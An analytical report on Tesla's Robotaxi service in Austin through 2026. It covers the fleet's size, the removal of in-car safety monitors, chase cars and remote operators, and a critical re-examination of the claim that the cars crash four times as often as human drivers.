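# Tesla's driverless robotaxi fleet in Austin: the March 2026 report of a drop to four cars

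## What was reported in March 2026, and the service it described

Tesla runs a taxi service in Austin, Texas, called Robotaxi, in which software drives the cars. On 13 March 2026 the car news site Jalopnik reported that the number of these cars operating without a Tesla employee aboard appeared to have fallen from eight to four. The article, *Tesla's 'Fleet' Of Unsupervised Robotaxis In Texas Appears To Have Been Cut*, relied on Robotaxi Tracker, an independent website that counts the cars from licence plates and rides that members of the public report. The tracker had listed at most eight cars without an employee aboard, and at least four of them had not been reported in the previous 30 days. It listed 37 Tesla robotaxis in Austin in total, including those with an employee aboard. Jalopnik also repeated a recent claim that Tesla's robotaxis crash four times as often as human drivers, a figure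 calculated for cars with an employee aboard.

The fleet has since grown many times over. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported more than 200 cars running without an employee in Texas and Florida in early September, and by December Tesla had 1,958 robotaxis on the Texas state register.

### Driver assistance and automated driving

A robotaxi is a car that carries paying passengers while software drives. Much of the dispute over Tesla's cars is about who, if anyone, has the job of watching the road. The usual terms for this come from SAE International's engineering standard *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which defines six levels, from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation).

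At Level 2, the software controls both steering and speed, but a human driver must stay fully engaged the whole time. The *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, classes this as driver assistance. It uses the term automated driving system (ADS) for Levels 3 to 5, where the software is meant to do all the driving within set limits, such as a particular area or kind of weather. A Level 4 system does not depend on a human to take over. PAVE's public handout *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that you are driving when Level 2 features are on, even if your feet are off the pedals, but not when Level 4 features are on. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026), Level 4 cars were in limited use in March 2026, for example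 as taxis in certain cities, including Austin.

Full Self-Driving (FSD) is Tesla's driving software. Despite the name, the version sold to car owners requires a driver who pays attention at all times. Mathews (2025), in *Elon Musk says first Tesla robotaxis in Austin will be a fleet*, classified that version as Level 2 and noted that a taxi with nobody watching implied a leap to Level 4. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, gave few details about how the company would make that leap. The same car model can operate at both levels because, under the SAE standard, the level applies to the feature in use. The level also depends on the role the designers intended for the human, regardless of what happens on the road. On that reading, a taxi with an employee aboard as a backup can still have an automated driving system if it is designed for the software to do all the driving.

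FSD works from cameras. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, also uses radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. *Elon Musk launches Tesla robotaxi service in Austin with $4.20 flat fee* (Condon, 2025) reported Musk's argument that using cameras alone lets Tesla expand quickly because it avoids the more expensive equipment. Waymo's approach had the stronger record in mid-2025, when Waymo had just completed its ten millionth paid ride and Tesla was starting with about a dozen cars. No taxi service had yet shown that cameras alone were enough, though it remained possible that they could be.

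Robotaxi companies also supplement the software with human supervision and operating limits. Tesla's safety monitors are employees who ride in the car and can stop it or take over. EVMagz (2025) reported that monitors in Austin sat in the front passenger seat on city streets and, once the service expanded to highways, in the driver's seat on highways. In the San Francisco Bay Area, where Tesla opened a related service in July 2025, they always sat in the driver's seat, according to Teslarati's *Tesla to ramp to 500 Robotaxis in Austin, 1,000 in Bay Area* (2025).

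A service area, or geofence, is the mapped zone where the cars pick up and drop off passengers. A remote operator is a person outside the car who can advise it or steer it over a data link. Before the launch, Tesla's finance chief described only the advisory kind, a "remote support" team that helps a car when it is blocking traffic or cannot determine how to proceed. Tesla calls a ride "unsupervised" when no employee is in the car, though newcomers could easily take the word to mean more. Electrek (2026) noted that Tesla still supervised those cars remotely and, earlier in the programme, had sent chase cars to follow them.

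### From a million robotaxis to a dozen

Musk had been forecasting such a service for years. In April 2019 he told investors that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. The number was less absurd than it looks beside a fleet of 37, because Tesla planned to send a software update to cars that customers already owned rather than build a million taxis. Owners could then lend their cars to the fleet when they weren't using them. Musk was still describing this plan in 2025. The plan required software that could drive unsupervised, which Tesla did not have in 2020. That October, it gave a small group of owners a test version of FSD that they had to supervise.

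In January 2025 Musk set a nearer and much smaller target, a paid service in Austin that June using FSD without supervision. By April Tesla planned to launch with 10 to 20 Model Ys, its compact SUV. Some analysts were surprised that Tesla had kept the June date. One, Alexander Potter of the investment bank Piper Sandler, wrote that he had feared Tesla "may gingerly walk away" from it. In May Musk said that Tesla could in theory have 10,000 cars running on the first day. Hetzner (2025) recalled this remark in *'Elon is gambling'* a month after the launch, when about ten cars were running.

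Tesla opened the service as scheduled on Sunday 22 June 2025, at a flat fare of $4.20, with a safety monitor in the front passenger seat of each car. Musk had insisted since January that there would be no safety drivers. The monitors were there to step in, so the rides were not unsupervised even as Tesla used the word, although someone in the passenger seat is not strictly a driver.

Nobody outside the company knew exactly how many cars took part. Condon gave 10 or 12, and Reuters' *Tesla's robotaxi peppered with driving mistakes in Texas tests* (2025) estimated about 10 to 20. Fortune (2025) found a clue to the scale in a picture of Tesla's command centre that Ashok Elluswamy, the head of the programme, had posted. A screen in it showed 112 rides and 499 miles, or about four and a half miles a ride. The cars kept to part of southern Austin and avoided difficult intersections and bad weather,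 and Tesla accepted no passengers under 18.

Tesla also chose the riders. Most were investors in the company or people with an online following for their posts about it, and many had travelled to Austin for the day. The service started about two hours late, and some riders then waited a long time for a car. Engadget's *Tesla’s first Robotaxi rides kick off in Austin, Texas* (2025) reports that people saw several driverless Waymos go past while they waited. It was not clear at first what the monitors could do. Livestreams showed them gripping a handle on the right side of the seat, which may have held emergency controls. Reuters described a later video in which a monitor pressed a button to stop the car when a delivery truck in front began to back up.

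### Filmed errors and first reactions

Riders filmed a great deal, and videos of the cars' errors appeared online within a day. The best-known video came from Rob Maurer, a Tesla investor who used to host a podcast about the company. His car entered a left-turn lane with its indicator on, wavered, and went straight ahead into a lane meant for oncoming traffic. It then crossed a double yellow line to get back, and a car behind honked. Reuters reported that the car was in the wrong lane for about six seconds, while CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis face scrutiny after erratic driving caught on camera* (2025) gives ten. Maurer said that there were no vehicles nearby and that he had not felt uncomfortable.

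The Los Angeles Times' *Tesla Robotaxi videos show speeding, driving into wrong lane* (2025) describes footage from two other riders in which one car reached 35 mph just after a 30 mph sign and another did 39 in a 35 mph zone. A third car stopped in the middle of the road after its passengers asked it to pull over. They had to speak to remote support twice before it set off for the right destination. Other clips showed a car driving over a curb, a sudden stop that threw a passenger's belongings to the floor, and people getting out at an intersection.

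None of the filmed incidents involved a collision. Reuters verified the locations of at least 11 of the videos, but clips like these cannot yield an error rate, and the same riders posted hours of trouble-free driving. It does matter who was filming. Most of the cameras belonged to people who wanted the service to succeed, so hostility to Tesla cannot explain what they recorded. (One exception is a video of a car braking hard near stopped police vehicles, which Ed Niedermeyer, the author of an "unvarnished" history of Tesla, posted.)

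NHTSA contacted Tesla on the Monday. CBS News overstated this by calling it an investigation. A product liability lawyer told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *U.S. regulators are circling after Tesla’s Robotaxi launch included unexpected behavior*, that such contact does not mean the agency has opened an investigation. The agency routinely asks for information after reports of questionable driving by automated cars, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Contacts Tesla on Robotaxi Issues Seen in Online Videos* (2025). It does not approve driving technology in advance. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the agency can order a recall or impose fines later if it finds a defect. It already had a formal investigation open into the version of FSD that owners use, begun in October 2024 after four crashes.

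On 1 July an NHTSA official wrote to Tesla with further questions, including one about the size of the fleet. Bloomberg Government's *NHTSA Staff Sought Ride in Tesla Robotaxis in Austin Last Month* (2025) reports that Tesla answered in meetings and asked the agency to keep the answers confidential, so no public version exists.

Tesla's shares were up by more than 9 per cent at one point on the Monday after the launch. Dan Ives, a Wedbush Securities analyst who had been among the riders, told clients that the cars "exceeded our expectations" and later called the test a "huge success" whose problems Tesla would fix. He was already recommending the shares, with a target price of $500 when they stood at $322, so his praise is weak independent evidence. Dan Levy of Barclays found the first day "largely uneventful" and warned against too much optimism about how fast the service would grow.

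University researchers disagreed about the videos. Alain Kornhauser of Princeton told Reuters that the cars had handled the situations "very well and likely better than even good drivers", and added that driving more slowly than the surrounding traffic would be more dangerous. That is a fair defence of the cars shown speeding, but not of the one shown in the wrong lane. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon had not expected so many videos of bad driving on the first day. Kara Kockelman of the University of Texas at Austin called it "pretty dangerous" to let passengers out in the middle of a six-lane road.

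Over the previous two years, Austin had also logged dozens of cases in which robotaxis run by Tesla's rivals blocked traffic, ignored police directions or could not cope with emergency vehicles. By June 2025, however, Waymo was carrying paying customers there with no safety monitor in the car.

A more serious incident came in July. A rider named Joe Tegtmeyer reported that his car tried to drive over a railway crossing as a train approached, and that the monitor had to stop it. He was otherwise delighted with the ride and wanted Tesla to add more cars. Elias Martinez, who runs a volunteer project that logs how owners' cars perform on FSD, told Hetzner that Tesla should not have launched even with ten cars. In his data, drivers had to make a critical intervention about every 340 miles. He assumed that the Austin cars were similar because they showed similar faults, such as driving in the wrong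 lane. That assumption may not hold, since the Austin cars were thought to run newer software and volunteers do not record a random sample of trips. Tegtmeyer's report is more direct evidence because it concerns the taxi service itself.

On 23 July, Tesla's finance chief told investors that the service had driven 7,000 autonomous miles with no major safety episodes (Fortune, 2025). Hetzner cites a figure of about 700,000 miles between crashes for the average American driver, so 7,000 miles without a serious crash would be unremarkable for almost any driver, good or bad. The mileage is more informative about the size of the operation. If about ten cars were in service for that month, each drove a little over 20 miles a day.

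### Forecasts for the end of 2025

On the same call Musk said Tesla would offer autonomous rides to "probably half the population of the U.S." by the end of the year, if regulators approved. Michigan Public's *Tesla profits slide 16%, despite Elon Musk's pivot back to his companies* (2025) noted that he did not explain how the company would expand that far from a test zone in one city of about a million people. By autumn the forecast was 8 to 10 metropolitan areas. In a podcast interview that Teslarati covered with about two months of the year left, he expected a thousand or more cars in the Bay Area and "probably 500 or more in the greater Austin area" by year's end. He also said in September, October and November that the monitors would be gone from at least large parts of Austin by then, and in early December he said this would take about three weeks.

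By that month, an online tracker had identified 32 Model Ys in the Austin service, about a sixteenth of the 500 forecast. Electrek's *Tesla’s Robotaxi project in Austin is much smaller than Musk claims* describes the tracker, which Ethan McKanna, a 19-year-old engineering student at Texas A&M University, built after working out how Tesla's app fetches its waiting times. McKanna thought that fewer than ten cars ran at the same time, and someone who had watched the depot told him the number was between one and five. In the previous week, the tracker had found no rides available about 60 per cent of the time. The app often attributed this to "high service demand", but Electrek thought a shortage of cars was more likely.

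McKanna's count of 32 cars is more reliable than his estimate of fewer than ten. The count is of individual cars he identified, and the true total could be higher if he missed some. He inferred the lower figure from erratic waiting times and from repeatedly getting the same car, and he called it speculative. Even if all 32 cars had been on the road all day, Musk's forecast would have been too high by more than 450.

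The other forecasts failed as well. At the end of 2025 Tesla was offering rides in two metropolitan areas, Austin and the Bay Area, and in the Bay Area an employee sat behind the wheel. Tesla gave its first paid rides without a safety monitor on 22 January 2026, in what Elluswamy called "a few" cars, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026).

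Musk later said that Tesla had "well over 500" robotaxis carrying paying customers across the Bay Area and Austin. Electrek doubted the figure because public evidence did not point to that many cars, and it objected to combining two services that work differently. Even if the figure was right, it did not show how many of the cars were in Austin.

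## January 2026: rides without a safety monitor in the car

In mid-December 2025, people in Austin began to film Tesla robotaxis with nobody in them. Jalopnik's *Elon Musk Says Tesla Robotaxis Without Safety Monitors Are Now Testing* describes a video of a Model Y driving through the city on 14 December, apparently without even a safety monitor. Musk confirmed in a reply to a repost of the video that testing was under way. Landymore's *We're Bracing for an Accident* reports that footage from that weekend showed at least two cars with an empty driver's seat.

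Tesla gave rides without monitors before Musk's year-end deadline, but only to its own employees. Klender, in *Tesla Robotaxi ride-hailing without a Safety Monitor proves to be difficult*, considered the goal met a couple of weeks late, because public rides didn't begin until January. Electrek's *Tesla starts Robotaxi rides without safety monitor in Austin* more critically describes the same events as a promise kept only on a technicality.

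The public rides began on Thursday 22 January 2026. Musk announced on X that Tesla had just started drives in Austin "with no safety monitor in the car", and recruited AI engineers in the same post. He attached a video that a rider had filmed from the back seat at a red light, with nobody behind the wheel. Transport Topics' *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Drivers Start in Austin* (2026) describes the person who posted the video as a former Tesla AI engineer.

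Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, wrote that rides without a safety monitor were "now publicly available in Austin", as Supercar Blondie's *Tesla makes history in Austin with first public Robotaxi rides* (2026) reports. He said Tesla was starting with "a few unsupervised vehicles" mixed into the fleet that had monitors, and that the ratio of unsupervised to monitored cars would increase over time. Molla's *The vast majority of Tesla Robotaxi rides in Austin* reports that observers put the starting number at two cars out of roughly 45.

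InsideEVs (2026) reported that the taxi service was now operating with only passengers in the car, but this was true of very few of its cars. Tesla's shares rose by as much as 4 per cent that day, while those of the ride-hailing companies Uber and Lyft fell by more than 3 per cent before recovering some of the loss.

### The following cars

Musk's wording was literally accurate, but Tesla employees were close by. On launch day Joe Tegtmeyer, the rider whose monitor had stopped his car at a railway crossing the previous July, posted a video of two robotaxis with no monitor inside. A black Tesla was driving close behind each one. Electrek's *Tesla didn't remove the Robotaxi 'safety monitor'* (2026) concluded that the company had moved the monitor to another vehicle.

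The video is good evidence that cars were following, but weaker evidence of what the people in them could do. Electrek wrote that they were "ready to intervene" but did not explain how. To stop the robotaxi, someone in the car behind would have needed a remote version of the monitor's stop button. Without one, they could only have watched and helped afterwards.

Hurd (2026), in *The Tesla Robotaxis Roaming Austin 'Without Safety Monitors' Are Accompanied by Cars*, expected the escort cars to stay for as long as FSD had limits that required a human. He also suggested a technical reason for Tesla's new confidence. Certain errors made earlier versions of the software hand control to the driver immediately, but a recent version keeps trying to recover by itself, which is useful in a taxi with no driver. Hurd's evidence that this worked was limited to two successful recoveries on a single drive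 from Los Angeles to New York.

On 28 January, six days after the launch, Tesla told investors that chase cars were no longer following the robotaxis. According to the call transcript in MarketBeat's *Tesla Q4 2025 Earnings Report* (2026), Musk said that "as of maybe yesterday or so" Tesla did not even have a chase car, and Elluswamy said that the service was continuing that day without a "rear car". An investor had submitted a question about chase cars, but Tesla's head of investor relations skipped it, saying Musk had already covered the subject.

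If Musk was right about the date, the following cars lasted about five days. The main evidence that they stopped is Tesla's word. On the day of the call, Electrek's *Tesla's 'unsupervised' Robotaxis vanish a week after pre-earnings announcement* (2026) also judged that Tesla had scaled back or paused the arrangement, but on the less flattering grounds that riders could not find any cars without monitors.

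The January escorts are well documented, by video and by Musk's own remark, but the evidence for later ones is thin. In March Jalopnik wrote that the cars "might still get tailed", which is a guess. In April Electrek (2026) wrote that the rides Tesla called unsupervised were often "just being supervised from outside the car". That could mean remote staff as well as a following car, and Electrek has elsewhere treated the chase cars as part of an earlier stage of the programme.

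### Remote staff

Tesla described its remote staff most fully in a letter of 26 March 2026 to US Senator Edward Markey, who had written to seven companies about the people who remotely assist their automated cars. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) published the replies. Tesla wrote that its software is designed to drive safely without remote assistance, and that its operators help only when the software or a rider sends a request. It said the operators watch a queue of these requests and "do not connect to vehicles at will".

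An operator who takes a request can talk to the passengers, send the car guidance or change its path. Operators can also move the car a short distance forwards or backwards, lock and unlock its doors, restart its systems or give it a new destination. As a last resort, they can drive it remotely. Tesla wrote that they can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less (elsewhere in the letter, only when it is stationary) and cannot then exceed 10 mph. Remote driving is meant for moving a car out of a bad position without waiting for someone to reach it.

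Under those rules, a remote operator could not take control of a car until it had almost stopped. Remote driving is therefore no substitute for a safety monitor, who can stop a car that is about to hit something at 30 mph.

It is harder to establish whether Tesla staff were watching the cars remotely. Electrek argued at the launch that Tesla relied heavily on remote watching, citing a company photograph of a control room with steering wheels in the background. The wheels are consistent with the remote driving that Tesla later acknowledged, but they don't show whether anyone watched each car throughout its trip. Tesla's letter implies that its remote assistance operators did not. Watching about two cars continuously would have taken very few people, and Tesla did not give Markey the number of operators at its centres in Austin and Palo Alto, although he had asked for it.

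Tesla also declined to disclose how often its remote operators step in, as did the six other companies covered in *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office. The senator's staff found Tesla's silence especially concerning because its operators may drive the cars. Tesla also gave no figure for the delay on the data link, which matters more when an operator is steering than when answering a question.

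Like Tesla, Waymo has remote staff who answer requests from its cars, but it told Markey that it uses no remote drivers and that its software can reject the advice it receives. Remote driving was still part of Tesla's service in June 2026, when Insurance Journal's *Tesla's Robotaxi Falls Short With Long Waits and Stalled Rides* (2026) reported that staff in Austin and the Bay Area could operate the cars and had crashed two at low speed.

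An "unsupervised" ride usually had remote help available on request and, for the first few days, another Tesla following the car. It could still count as Level 4 driving under the SAE standard. Electrek applied a stricter test, which required the car to operate safely with no human backup ready to intervene, and the escorted cars failed it.

Tesla's own usage was looser than either. An investor asked on the January call when FSD would be 100 per cent unsupervised, and Musk answered that it already was, citing the empty cars in Austin. He then said Tesla would reduce driver monitoring in customers' cars with each successful release, so those customers still had to supervise. In the letter to Markey, Tesla dated its "fully autonomous rideshare service" from June 2025, although every public ride had a monitor for the first seven months.

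### David Moss's search

David Moss, a Tesla enthusiast known for driving 10,000 miles on FSD without intervening, travelled to Austin to ride in a robotaxi without a safety monitor. Klender reported 38 failed attempts in about four days. By Tuesday 27 January Moss had taken 42 rides, all with a monitor aboard, and in the last five the monitor was in the driver's seat. Gizmodo (2026) reported that he was still looking on Wednesday night after 54 rides. Insurance Journal reports that it took 58 robotaxis before he got one without a monitor.

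Some of this was bad timing, because an ice storm reached Austin on 24 January and Tesla suspended the service for two days. Moss also found it hard to get any ride, and said that on each trip he saw four or five Teslas that were mapping the area and could have been carrying passengers instead.

Electrek took Moss's first 42 rides, all with a monitor, as a sign that the announcement was a marketing stunt, since a real service would have given him at least one ride without one. How strongly the rides support that view depends on how many cars were in service. If two of 45 cars had no monitor and each ride was equally likely to be in any car, the chance of 42 monitored rides in a row was (43/45)⁴², or about 15 per cent, which is low but not remarkable. But Tesla probably did not have all 45 cars on the road. If only ten were running and two of those had no monitor, the chance falls to 0.8⁴²,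 less than one in 10,000. Moss's record therefore suggests that the cars without monitors were either a very small share of those in service or often not available where he was. The second is plausible, because Tesla kept them to a limited part of its Austin service area until June.

Gizmodo raised another possibility, that Tesla was giving previews to its most loyal influencers and that ordinary customers could not get rides without a monitor. It asked Tesla whether any paying customer had taken such a ride. On the earnings call, Musk described them as "randomly selected paid rides", and Elluswamy said that some customers had taken them the previous week. Neither said how many rides had taken place, and Fortune (2026) noted that the number was unclear. Moss's experience counts somewhat against Gizmodo's theory. He was a well-known fan who was publicly asking for a ride, so he would have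 been an obvious choice if Tesla were picking passengers for publicity.

Rides without a monitor in the car were still rare more than a month after the launch. Molla reported that analysts at the investment bank Jefferies took 15 Robotaxi rides in Austin and had no monitor on two of them, though 15 rides are too few to show whether the share had grown. The analysts also found that Robotaxis cost less than Waymos or ordinary Ubers in the same area but took noticeably longer to arrive and to complete a trip.

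### Caution or display

Klender thought Tesla's approach was a good strategy that put safety first. Waymo also began with safety drivers and removed them gradually. Musk told investors that Tesla was being "very cautious" because it wanted no injuries or serious accidents, and was "just being paranoid about safety". Elluswamy said that running a larger fleet with monitors let Tesla learn about practical problems such as charging while its engineers worked on driving without them. Tesla's finance chief said the company was still doing so much validation and testing that revenue and cost per mile were not yet worth discussing.

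Tesla had good reason to be careful. It had already reported crashes from cars with monitors, and Garrett Nelson, an analyst at the research firm CFRA, told Bloomberg in June that the potential liability and regulatory consequences of a mistake were "enormous". For example, Cruise, the robotaxi business owned by General Motors, lost its operating permit after one of its cars struck and injured a pedestrian in California in 2023. General Motors eventually closed the business.

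Electrek acknowledged the cautious reading but leaned towards a cynical one, that Tesla wanted to advertise unsupervised robotaxis while nearly all of its cars had monitors. It noted that the announcement came less than a week before Tesla's earnings report. It added that Tesla had celebrated a Model Y driving itself 15 miles from the factory to a customer's home in June 2025, but had not repeated such a delivery seven months later.

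The timing is suggestive but not strong evidence. Tesla had been aiming for the end of December, so a delay of a few weeks would have brought the launch close to the January earnings call whatever the motive. The comparison with the delivery looks weaker now, because Tesla did repeat the rides. A Bloomberg reporter took ten rides in Austin around the start of June, and only three had a monitor. By 20 August the whole Austin fleet appeared to be running without monitors, according to *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026). Electrek's test, proposed in January, was whether Tesla would still be running mostly supervised cars six months later, and on this evidence it was not.

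There is better support for a milder criticism, that Tesla announced the change before its software was ready for more than a handful of cars. Bryant Walker Smith, who studies automated vehicles at the University of South Carolina, said in June that Tesla was "clearly not confident in the reliability of their technologies" and that the Texas service seemed to be mostly a publicity move or a showcase for investors. Musk had blamed regulators for the slow progress, but Texas imposed few rules. In April he said instead that cars programmed for maximum safety became "paranoid" and got stuck, for instance at railway crossings or broken traffic lights. Smith saw such problems as likely signs that the technology was not ready.

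The two readings are more compatible than their proponents allow, since a company that knows its software is not ready ought to proceed slowly. Tesla is open to criticism for what it told the public. Neither Musk nor Elluswamy mentioned the cars following the robotaxis on 22 January, and Musk brought them up only after they were, by his account, gone. He also told investors that they would see the amount of autonomy "increase dramatically" essentially every month. More than a month later, Molla could find no sign of an increase.

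## February 2026: the claim that the robotaxis crash four times as often as people

The fourfold figure that Jalopnik repeated in March comes from Electrek's *Tesla ‘Robotaxi’ adds 5 more crashes in Austin in a month*, published on 17 February 2026. Its writer, Fred Lambert, counted 14 crashes in federal records, estimated how far Tesla's cars had driven in Austin, and compared the result with a figure Tesla publishes for American drivers in general. All 14 crashes happened with a safety monitor in the car.

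Other outlets soon repeated the claim. EVXL published *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Crash Every 57,000 Miles* (2026) the same day. Fortune reported that the crash rate was nearly four times that of human drivers in *Elon Musk’s biggest bet hits a pothole* (Grzelewski, 2026) on 18 February, and repeated the claim in *By Tesla’s own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse* (Gioino, 2026) on 26 February. All three articles relied on Lambert's mileage estimate, so they add no independent support. Gioino also introduced two mistakes. The article attributes the list of crashes to a Tesla safety report, but the list comes from NHTSA's database. It also describes the benchmark as the average American driver "(of a Tesla)", but Tesla meant it to represent all American drivers. Tesla did not respond to Gioino's request for comment.

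### What companies have to report

Lambert took the crash count from reports that Tesla filed under NHTSA's Standing General Order, which since 2021 has required named companies to report crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance. The version that applies to Robotaxi, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025, six days before the service opened.

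The order defines a crash as any physical impact with another road user or property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. There is no minimum speed, and fault is irrelevant. A car can be "involved" without touching anything if its braking or steering contributed to someone else's collision. The automated system must have been on at some point between 30 seconds before the impact and the end of the crash.

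Companies have five days to report a crash in which someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag inflates, a vehicle needs towing, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, a cyclist or another "vulnerable road user". Less serious crashes of automated cars go into a monthly report if the company expects the damage to exceed $1,000. Below that amount, the company must still report the crash if the automated car was the only vehicle involved or if it struck something. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* points out that nobody has to report a crash without serious consequences in which another vehicle hits an automated car and does less than $1,000 of damage.

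A robotaxi that backs into a post at 1 mph and scratches its bumper therefore counts as a crash. Few human drivers would report that, but Tesla has good reason to, because the penalty for not reporting can reach $27,874 per violation per day.

The order does not require companies to report how many cars they run or how far the cars drive, so anyone calculating a crash rate has to get the mileage elsewhere. NHTSA warns that it has not adjusted its crash counts for distance, so a company may have more crashes only because its cars drove more miles.

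### The 14 crashes

Tesla reported three crashes in July 2025, four in September, one each in October, November and December, and four in the first half of January 2026. Most happened at very low speed.

| Speed of the Tesla | Crashes | Other party or object | Injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 mph | 4 | SUV, cyclist, bus, one listed as "other" | None reported |
| 1 to 8 mph | 7 | Three fixed objects, a pole or tree, an SUV, a car, a heavy truck | Two minor, one of them with hospitalisation |
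| 17 to 27 mph | 3 | A fixed object, an animal, one listed as "other" | None reported |

These are the Teslas' speeds, so they are little help in judging how hard a moving truck or SUV may have hit one. The entry for the car that hit an animal is inconsistent, listing its speed as 27 mph but its movement as stopped. Lambert's February list has a stationary car in the November crash, while Electrek's *Tesla’s own Robotaxi data confirms crash rate 3x worse than humans*, from 29 January, describes the same crash as a right-turn collision.

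Tesla originally reported a July crash, in which a Model Y turning right at 2 mph collided with an SUV, as property damage only. In December it filed a third version of the report that raised the severity to a minor injury with hospitalisation. Electrek called this a delayed admission that someone had needed hospital treatment, but Tesla may not have known about the injury earlier. The deadline in the order runs from the day a company hears of an injury, and NHTSA does not require companies to look for injuries. A person who seemed fine in July could have sent Tesla a claim in the autumn. NHTSA also asks companies to report the highest severity alleged, whether or not they have verified it. The revised report is a reason to ask what happened, but it does not establish that Tesla hid an injury.

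A description of the crash might have settled the matter, but Tesla withheld the descriptions of all 14 crashes. The order lets companies claim confidentiality for three items: the software version, whether the car was within the conditions it was designed for, and the "narrative", a short written account of the crash. NHTSA tells companies to mark only the specific words that need protection, but Tesla had every narrative blacked out in full. Electrek reported that no other automated-car operator in the database did this systematically. NHTSA keeps such material confidential until its chief counsel rules on the request, so the redactions do not mean that the agency agreed with Tesla.

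For contrast, Electrek quoted a typical Waymo narrative, in which a Waymo had stopped for a pedestrian and a car hit it from behind. For Tesla's collision with a bus in January, the public knew only the kind of damage and that the Tesla was stopped. The bus may have scraped a waiting Tesla, or the Tesla may have stopped where the bus needed to go. Dan O'Dowd, whose group The Dawn Project campaigns on software safety, told Fortune that Tesla was "terrified of the public learning how defective its software is." Tesla's secrecy is consistent with that, but also with ordinary legal caution. Tesla released the narratives in May 2026, long after the fourfold claim had spread.

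### From 14 crashes to four times

Lambert divided 800,000 miles by 14 crashes and got one crash every 57,000 miles. Tesla's Vehicle Safety Report estimates that the average American driver has a minor collision every 229,000 miles and a major one every 699,000. The claim that the robotaxis crash four times as often comes from dividing 229,000 by 57,000.

The benchmark was a shrewd choice, because Tesla uses the same figure to advertise FSD and can hardly call it unfair to human drivers. It could still be the wrong figure for comparing robotaxi crashes with human ones.

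Lambert also compared the robotaxis with a national average of about one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles, which makes their crash rate 8.75 times the human rate. Lambert rounded this to eight, and EVXL's *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026) rounded it to nearly nine. But police never hear about many minor crashes. With those included, EVXL put the human average at closer to one crash per 200,000 miles, which lowers the ratio to 3.5.

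That adjustment is about the right size. On its website, Tesla cites NHTSA research which found that 60 per cent of crashes with only property damage, and 32 per cent of injury crashes, go unreported. It also notes that property-damage crashes made up about 72 per cent of the police-reported total in 2023. Those figures imply about 2.2 crashes for each one that police record, or about one crash every 226,000 miles.

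Both benchmarks count crashes rather than the vehicles in them, which makes the robotaxis look worse. One crash per 500,000 miles is roughly what you get by dividing all the miles Americans drive in a year by the six million or so crashes that police record. But most crashes involve at least two vehicles, so the average car is in a crash more often than that. If every crash involved exactly two cars, the average car would be in a police-reported crash every 250,000 miles. The ratio of 8.75 would fall to about 4.4, and the ratio of 3.5 to about 1.75. Tesla's benchmark avoids this problem because Tesla counted the vehicles in crashes.

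The change of benchmark also explains why Electrek's headlines became more alarming. In January it counted nine crashes in about 500,000 miles, or one every 55,000, and its headline figure of three times worse than humans fits the 200,000-mile benchmark. In February the rate improved very slightly, to one crash every 57,000 miles, but Electrek raised its headline figure to four times and wrote that the crash rate "continues to deteriorate". The ratio had risen because Lambert now used the 229,000-mile benchmark.

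With only 14 crashes, chance could also affect the ratio. If crashes occur independently and at a steady rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the expected number is 7.7 to 23.5. That puts the ratio between about 2.2 and 6.7. If the mileage and the benchmark are right, bad luck is therefore not a plausible explanation for the whole gap.

### How far the cars had driven

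The mileage is probably wrong. Lambert wrote that Tesla's report for the fourth quarter of 2025 showed roughly 700,000 paid miles through November, and extrapolated to 800,000 by mid-January. Less than three weeks earlier, Electrek had read about 500,000 miles for November off a chart in the same report. Tesla North's *Tesla Q4 Earnings* (2026) gives a total of more than 600,000. Robotaxi Tracker's *Methodology* lists 650,000 for 28 January, the day of Tesla's earnings call, and attributes the figure to Tesla. If that is correct, the cars cannot have reached 700,000 two months earlier.

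Robotaxi Tracker also lists 250,000 miles for 22 October. If the total rose steadily between the two dates, it was about 600,000 in mid-January. Fourteen crashes in 600,000 miles is one every 43,000 miles, which raises the ratio to Tesla's benchmark from 4.0 to 5.3, so Lambert's apparent error made the robotaxis' crash rate look lower.

It is also unclear whether all of those miles were driven in Austin, though Robotaxi Tracker counts them that way. Tesla's *Q1 2026 Update* (2026) and *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) both print the chart of paid Robotaxi miles next to a list of cities that includes the San Francisco Bay Area, where an employee sits behind the wheel. Neither breaks down the miles by city.

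Later totals suggest that the chart does include California. By July 2026 paying customers had travelled 2.5 million miles, 380,000 of them without a monitor in the car, according to CTV News. That leaves almost 1.5 million miles with an employee aboard since late January, or more than 8,000 a day. Robotaxi Tracker listed 37 Teslas in Austin in March. Each would have had to carry passengers for over 200 miles a day to cover that distance, yet customers often could not get a car. The Bay Area probably supplied most of the miles.

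However, Webull's *Tesla (TSLA) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025) records that Tesla had by then driven a quarter of a million miles in Austin and over a million in the Bay Area. A chart that included every Bay Area mile would have passed a million long before January. So the chart either left out California in 2025 or included only miles with a paying passenger, which would have to be a small share of the driving there.

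If the 600,000 miles included some from California, the crash rate in Austin was even higher. The October figure of 250,000 miles was for Austin alone, so it allows a rough check. Tesla had seven crashes there by the end of September, or one every 36,000 miles. That is 6.4 times the benchmark rate, although with so few crashes the 95 per cent interval runs from about 2.6 to 13 times.

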